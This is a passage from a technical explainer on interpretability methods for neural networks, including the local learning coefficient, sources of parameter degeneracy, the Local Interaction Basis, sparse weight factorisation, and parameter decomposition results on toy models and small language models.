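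So a network's LLC doesn't determine whether its channels match human concepts, or how many channels a circuit needs. It might still be correlated with these things among trained networks, if training produces some bases more often than others. Nobody has shown such a correlation.

### What the LLC might still track

One reply is that the LLC might track the length of the algorithm, which a rotation doesn't change, rather than anything about channels. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) sketches such a link for Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. Researchers can give these machines an LLC by allowing random errors in their code. The link is plausible because errors in code that a machine never uses don't affect its output, so that code adds nothing to the LLC.

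Murfet and Troiani (2025) show in *Programs as Singularities* that two programs with identical outputs can have loss landscapes with different geometry, so the geometry can reflect how a program works as well as what it outputs. But they also show why a low local learning coefficient (LLC) needn't mean a short program. If a program corrects its own errors, small errors in its code do less harm, which limits how high its LLC can be. Error correction takes extra code, so a longer program can have a lower LLC. In the argument over the sceptical essay *My criticism of singular learning theory*, even a defender of the theory accepted that program length and the LLC may measure different things.

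Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, states more exactly what someone would have to prove. If a fraction $1/1{,}024$ of all weight settings give nearly the same function, specifying that function takes $\log_2 1{,}024$, or 10, bits. The link to program length then needs two claims:

- A function that takes few bits to specify in the network also has a short program.
- A function with a short program also takes few bits to specify in the network.

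Bushnaq guesses that something like the first claim is true, and thinks the second is false for some architectures and unproved for transformers. The first is more useful here because it would mean that a very degenerate network has a short description, though people may still struggle to find or understand it.

Another reply is that researchers can use the LLC to find the parts of a network worth studying. Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B. They gave the model strings of nested brackets and estimated an LLC for each of its 144 attention heads and MLPs by varying only that component's weights. Removing components with higher LLCs tended to change the predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in ordinary text, the correlation fell to 0.16. A low LLC here mostly indicates that the task doesn't depend on the component, much as it indicated idle parameters in the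 toy model.

The LLC might also guide the search for a better basis. If a network has a million weights but an effective parameter count of 10,000, the conjecture by Bushnaq and colleagues implies that a version with 10,000 parameters could reproduce its behaviour up to the chosen level of noise. Knowing the count isn't enough to build that version, so Bushnaq and colleagues look for specific causes of degeneracy, such as activations that always vary together. They propose a new set of directions, called the interaction basis, that removes some of these causes.

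## Rewriting a trained network in fewer or sparser parts

Pruning and narrowing change the network itself. Another approach is to rewrite the network, keeping its function and simplifying only its description.

A rewrite can leave out parameters that are free to change without affecting the network's function. In a 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that such parameters hide a network's structure. They identified three sources of this freedom and don't expect the list to be complete.

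### Three sources of unused parameters

The effect of a small change to a weight is the product of two numbers. If $W_{ij}$ connects neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ in the next layer, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}\,a_j,$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $p_i$ is the sum that enters neuron $i$. If the activations in a layer always obey some linear relationship, so do the effects of the weights that read them, and certain changes to those weights cancel out. The same is true of the gradients $\partial f/\partial p_i$.

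Take a layer of four neurons that feeds five others through 20 weights, and suppose the fourth neuron's activation always equals the sum of the first two. The layer's activations then have rank three. If one of the five receiving neurons has weights (2, −1, 3, 4), it computes

$$2a_1 - a_2 + 3a_3 + 4a_4 = 6a_1 + 3a_2 + 3a_3,$$

because $a_4 = a_1 + a_2$. The weights (6, 3, 3, 0) therefore do the same job. Each of the five receiving neurons has one free parameter of this kind, so five of the 20 weights are free and only 15 matter. Making the same change for all five disconnects the fourth neuron from the next layer.

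Activations in real networks never obey such a relationship exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if the activations vary along it by less than about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the difference in loss that they treat as noise.

The second source is linearly dependent gradients. Suppose the rest of the network depends only on the sum of two neurons' inputs. Raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount then leaves the output unchanged. If four neurons with independent activations feed this layer, each neuron's weights to the two inputs can be changed by equal and opposite amounts, so as many as four parameters are free. The number may be lower because gradients describe only small changes, and larger changes might still alter the output.

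The third source is neurons that fire on the same inputs. When two such ReLU neurons are on, ReLU passes their sums through unchanged, so one can mix the two sums and have the next layer undo the mixing, provided the mixed neurons still switch on for the same inputs. A block of $s$ synchronised neurons has up to $s^2$ free parameters, so three neurons that fire together have up to nine. Three neurons that fire on different inputs have only three, one for scaling each neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down. If a whole layer fires together, the weight matrices on either side of it act as a single matrix.

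Bushnaq and colleagues showed how to use this freedom to describe networks of ordinary ReLU layers more sparsely. For every parameter freed by dependent activations or synchronised neurons, they can choose new directions so that at least one pair of directions in neighbouring layers doesn't interact. Degeneracy therefore makes circuits sparser, at least in the right coordinates. But the method is awkward to use when the dependence is only approximate, as it is in practice.

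### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, developed a practical version. It handles the first two sources of freedom but not synchronised neurons. For each layer, starting from the last, it works as follows:

1. Find the directions in which the layer's activations vary, called principal components, and drop those with almost no variation.
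2. Rescale the remaining directions so that activations vary equally along all of them.
3. Measure on many inputs how a small change in each direction affects each feature of the next layer. These numbers form the Jacobian.
4. Drop the directions that barely affect the next layer, and rotate the rest to line up with the Jacobian's singular vectors, the directions that summarise its effects.

The rotation is meant to remove connections. Suppose one layer affects the next through the matrix

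$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each of two inputs affects both outputs, so there are four connections. If we describe both layers by the sum and the difference of their two numbers, the sum is multiplied by 4 and the difference by 2, so only two connections remain. In a network with nonlinear neurons, the Jacobian changes from input to input, so no single rotation can do this perfectly for every input. The researchers also haven't proved that their rotation leaves the fewest connections.

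They compared the method with principal components alone, which keep any direction with a lot of variation even if it doesn't affect later layers. In five small transformers trained to add modulo 113, the principal components of the middle layer included about 14 features that were irrelevant to the output, while the new basis included three. But the features in the new basis were no cleaner. These networks add by combining waves, so the researchers counted the features for which a single frequency explained more than 90% of the variation. In four of the five transformers, principal components had at least as many of these as the new basis.

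The method did better on small CIFAR-10 classifiers, which classified 47–48% of photographs correctly. It always needed fewer connections than principal components did to preserve accuracy, and in one network 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough. It also isolated a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. In the final layer, a random animal scored higher along this direction than a random vehicle 93.2% of the time, close to the full model's 94.6%. When the researchers set each photograph's value along the direction to the average for its correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is consistent with the network using the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

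The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the four most important directions in a middle layer mostly encoded a token's position in the text, and principal component analysis produced similar directions. The researchers could make little sense of a random sample of the other directions. One direction responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but that description didn't explain its moderate activations.

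The new basis also made connections hardly any sparser. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80–95% of connections with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight, unreliable advantage. The advantage was more consistent in Tinystories-1M, a much smaller model, perhaps because they could fit the basis to more data. They judged that the improvement in GPT-2 was too small to make a new kind of analysis possible.

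The researchers speculate that the cause is the method's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Rotating a layer with 768 dimensions gives at most 768 new directions. If the layer stores thousands of features in superposition, most of them can't have their own direction, just as no choice of two axes can separate the five features in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon. The experiments don't rule out a poor choice of rotation as the cause instead.

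### Simplifications that fail on new data

A rewrite can also go wrong by matching the network only on familiar inputs. In the four-neuron example, the fourth activation equalled the sum of the first two on all the training data. The table compares three sets of weights that are equivalent under this rule, on a familiar input that obeys it and a new one that doesn't:

| Weights | Familiar input (1, 2, 1, 3) | New input (1, 2, 1, 5) |
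|---|---|---|
| Original: (2, −1, 3, 4) | 15 | 23 |
| Smallest equivalent: (3, 0, 3, 3) | 15 | 21 |
| Fourth neuron disconnected: (6, 3, 3, 0) | 15 | 15 |

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay pushes a network towards the middle row. With those weights, any part of an input that breaks the rule has no effect on the output. It does have an effect with the weights that disconnect the fourth neuron, so the sparser description still makes a different prediction.

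In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found this problem in two-layer transformers trained to close brackets of 20 types nested up to 10 deep. The second layer's attention head compares queries with keys to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The researchers simplified these queries and keys either by projecting them onto a few directions or by replacing each with the centre of the nearest cluster. They then checked whether the simplified model still made the same predictions as the original.

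With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model matched the original almost perfectly on bracket arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original still closed nearly all brackets correctly, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's. With eight dimensions, the simplified model also failed on some brackets nested 11 or 12 deep that the original closed correctly. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original had learned.

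The simplified queries and keys seem to have lost the finer detail of how deep each bracket is. They still captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which are enough for most familiar examples. Methods that keep the directions with the most variation can discard a weak signal that matters only in unusual cases.

A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. When Friedman and colleagues made the head give all its attention to the highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. A simplification can therefore match the original on one kind of new data but not another, and an explanation based on this one would miss mistakes the original makes on deeper nesting.

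The researchers found smaller gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying one head that copies such words cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. The researchers found no clear gap on Java code that was nested more deeply than the training code, perhaps because other clues in real code help a model choose the right bracket.

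Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but researchers can't include every situation where they might want to predict the model's behaviour. Friedman and colleagues also simplified only one attention head at a time, so rewriting a whole circuit could produce larger errors.

### New units with few connections

The Local Interaction Basis only rotated a layer's directions. Sparse Weight Decomposition, the method that Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, instead adds new units by replacing a weight matrix $W$ with a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. For an input $h$,

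$$hW \approx \sum_i (h A_{:,i})\,B_{i,:}.$$

Column $i$ of $A$ holds unit $i$'s input weights, and row $i$ of $B$ holds its output weights. Because the units' contributions are summed, a researcher can replace one unit's activation with its average without changing the other units' activations in that matrix.

The fitting procedure fixes the number of nonzero entries, then alternates between improving $A$ and $B$. It measures the error on activations from real text, so the limited connections go to directions the model uses. For one matrix in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens of text were enough, compared with about a million for competing methods that train a replacement.

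Among replacements that predicted text about equally well, Yan and colleagues' circuits needed fewer units and fewer connections than those from competing methods. The lower unit count is more informative, because sparse units have an automatic advantage when researchers count connections.

To test whether new units are enough by themselves, they also factorised the GPT-2 matrix exactly, once by singular value decomposition and once with random directions at right angles to each other. In both versions, every unit was connected to almost every input and output, and the circuits needed more connections than the sparse ones. The automatic advantage of sparse units matters most in this comparison. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a dense unit has 3,840 connections. If 768 sparse units share half as many connections as the original matrix has weights, each has about 1,540. A dense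 circuit would then have 2.5 times as many connections as a sparse circuit with the same number of units.

A unit with over 1,000 connections is also much more densely connected than the readable neurons in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models. Yan and colleagues tried to interpret six units that mattered for completing a span of years with a later year. Judging by the text that activated each unit most strongly, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. The sample is small and leaves out weaker activations.

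The method can use more units than a layer has dimensions, but the published results don't depend on this. One GPT-2 experiment had 9,208 units across 12 matrices, or about 767 per matrix, which is almost the width of the residual stream. The method's advantage over a rotation therefore seems to come from sparse connections and from directions that don't have to be at right angles, rather than from extra units.

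Fitting to real text also brings back the problem that Friedman and colleagues found. At 75% sparsity, Yan and colleagues' version fitted to the weights alone had a relative error of 0.366 against the original matrix, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to text. But the version fitted to text predicted text better. Its errors had shifted to directions that ordinary text rarely uses, where an unusual input might still expose them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a good average match doesn't guarantee agreement on every input. They also warn that different data, starting points or sparsity levels can give different units, so their circuits aren't unique.

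### Splitting the weights into parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, took another approach. Instead of describing a layer's activations in new directions, their Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition splits the network's weights into components. Each component is a full set of weights for the network, most of them ideally zero, and can span several layers. Training pushes the components towards three goals:

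- They should add up to the original weights.
- Only a few should be needed for any one input.
- Each should be simple, meaning that its weight matrices have low rank.

For the second goal, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the top contributors and trains them to reproduce the original output. The third goal prevents a trivial solution in which one component contains the whole network.

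Together, the last two goals shorten the description of the weights used on each input. If $s_c(x)$ is 1 when component $c$ is active on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_c s_c(x) \sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l}),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the component's weight matrix in layer $l$. In practice the method uses a smooth substitute, because rank jumps between whole numbers.

One of their tests used a toy model by Elhage and colleagues that stores 40 features in 10 dimensions. Its weight matrix has rank 10, so treating it as a single component gives a complexity of 10 on every input. Splitting it into 40 rank-one components, one for each feature, gives a complexity of 2 when two features are active. The split would be more complex than the single component if more than 10 features were active, so it is simpler only because features are rare. Singular value decomposition couldn't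 find this split, since it gives at most 10 components.

The method recovered the 40 components almost exactly. The average cosine similarity between a feature's true weights and the matching component was 0.996, though the components were about 6% too small. A version with five features in two dimensions gave a similarity of 0.998, but it was harder to train and needed a change to the method that didn't help elsewhere.

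In a harder test, 50 neurons had to compute 100 functions of the form $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, one for each input. The method found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. When Braun and colleagues activated a single input and removed half of the components at random, the output barely changed if the component for that input stayed, but changed a great deal if they removed it too. Some components also computed part of a second function, and this became more common when they spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

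The toy results show that a decomposition can separate computations that share neurons, but the method doesn't scale. Every component is as large as the network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. The results are also sensitive to the training settings, and gradient-based estimates of how much a component matters can be wrong.

### From toy models to a small language model

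Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, published later in 2025, uses fewer computing resources and relies less on gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues now build each component from rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. Each piece of a 768 × 768 matrix can be stored as only 1,536 numbers. Researchers can group the pieces into larger components afterwards.

A second network learns to predict how important each piece is on each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, one with importance 0.3 keeps at least 30% of its strength, and one with importance 0 may be removed completely. Training pushes the importance values down while requiring the output to stay the same. A piece can therefore have low importance only if the output stays the same when the piece is partly or fully removed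 along with many different combinations of other pieces.

Researchers applied this version to toy models and to one layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues then used a successor, which also searches for the most damaging combinations, to decompose all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their 67-million-parameter language model. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token.

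The full set of pieces predicts text almost as well as the original model, but using only the important ones costs accuracy:

| Pieces used | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 |
| Pieces with any importance | 2.94 |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so an explanation based on the important pieces leaves out much of what the model learned later.

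The pieces are fairly easy to interpret one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a piece mattered and one on which it didn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. When the researchers ignored very small importance values, the pieces scored about as well as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time.

The pieces also did not show the feature splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. When the researchers made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly stricter count, while transcoders with larger dictionaries used almost all of the extra entries. Splitting makes a description look sparser without revealing anything about the network, so its absence supports the claim that the pieces reflect how the network works.

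Some pieces describe computations that are spread across several architectural units. In the second layer, one piece of the query matrix and one of the key matrix make several attention heads attend to the text just before each token. Someone studying one head at a time would see only part of this behaviour. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

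### Why new parts can help where removal didn't

Removing a weight or a neuron changes the network for every input, so it is safe only if no input needs that part. A description can use different parts for different inputs. Suppose a layer stores two features in opposite directions of one dimension, with weights (1, −1). Removing either weight loses a feature, and removing the dimension loses both. But we can write the weights as

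$$(1, -1) = (1, 0) + (0, -1),$$

and explain any input on which only one feature is active with just one of the two parts. The network loses nothing, because the parts still add up to the original weights.

This may explain why the circuits in Zhang's pruned vision transformer were no smaller, since nearly every one of its original neurons and channels may be needed for some image or other. Nobody has tried describing Zhang's models in new units.

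Rewriting a network in new units isn't enough to make it easier to interpret, as the Local Interaction Basis and the dense factorisations of GPT-2 show. It's also unclear whether a description needs more parts than dimensions. The 24 matrices in the decomposed language model have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so an ordinary factorisation could have more parts than the roughly 10,000 that remained in use in the decomposition. The larger difference is that an ordinary factorisation uses nearly all its parts on every token, while the decomposition needs about 205.

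That saving applies to one token at a time. Someone who wants to understand the whole model still has to learn what 10,000 pieces do and how they interact. The full description is long, though far shorter than a list of 28 million separate weights.

The evidence from larger models is limited, since Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix at a time in them. In GPT-2 small, where they replaced every attention and MLP matrix, accumulated errors raised the loss to 3.90, and further training reduced it to 3.44. They also tried the newest parameter decomposition method on a single GPT-2 matrix, but it stopped improving before it matched the other methods closely enough to compare circuits. This suggests that the method doesn't transfer easily to other models, though its developers might have tuned it better.

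It is also unsettled whether the decomposition is faithful to the original model. In the 67-million-parameter model, an adversary chose which supposedly unimportant pieces to remove. When it took 20 steps to choose, the predictions changed moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. With 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2 and the predictions no longer resembled the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that a better decomposition would withstand more of these attacks.

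They changed one of their pieces and got the model to complete emoticons as surprised faces. However, a conventional small update trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects at the same level of success. They had also chosen emoticons because a few pieces seemed to deal only with them.

Even their detailed diagrams show only which pieces affect which others and how strongly, not the function that combines these effects at each nonlinear neuron. The diagrams aren't an algorithm, because nobody can yet calculate the model's output from one without running the model.
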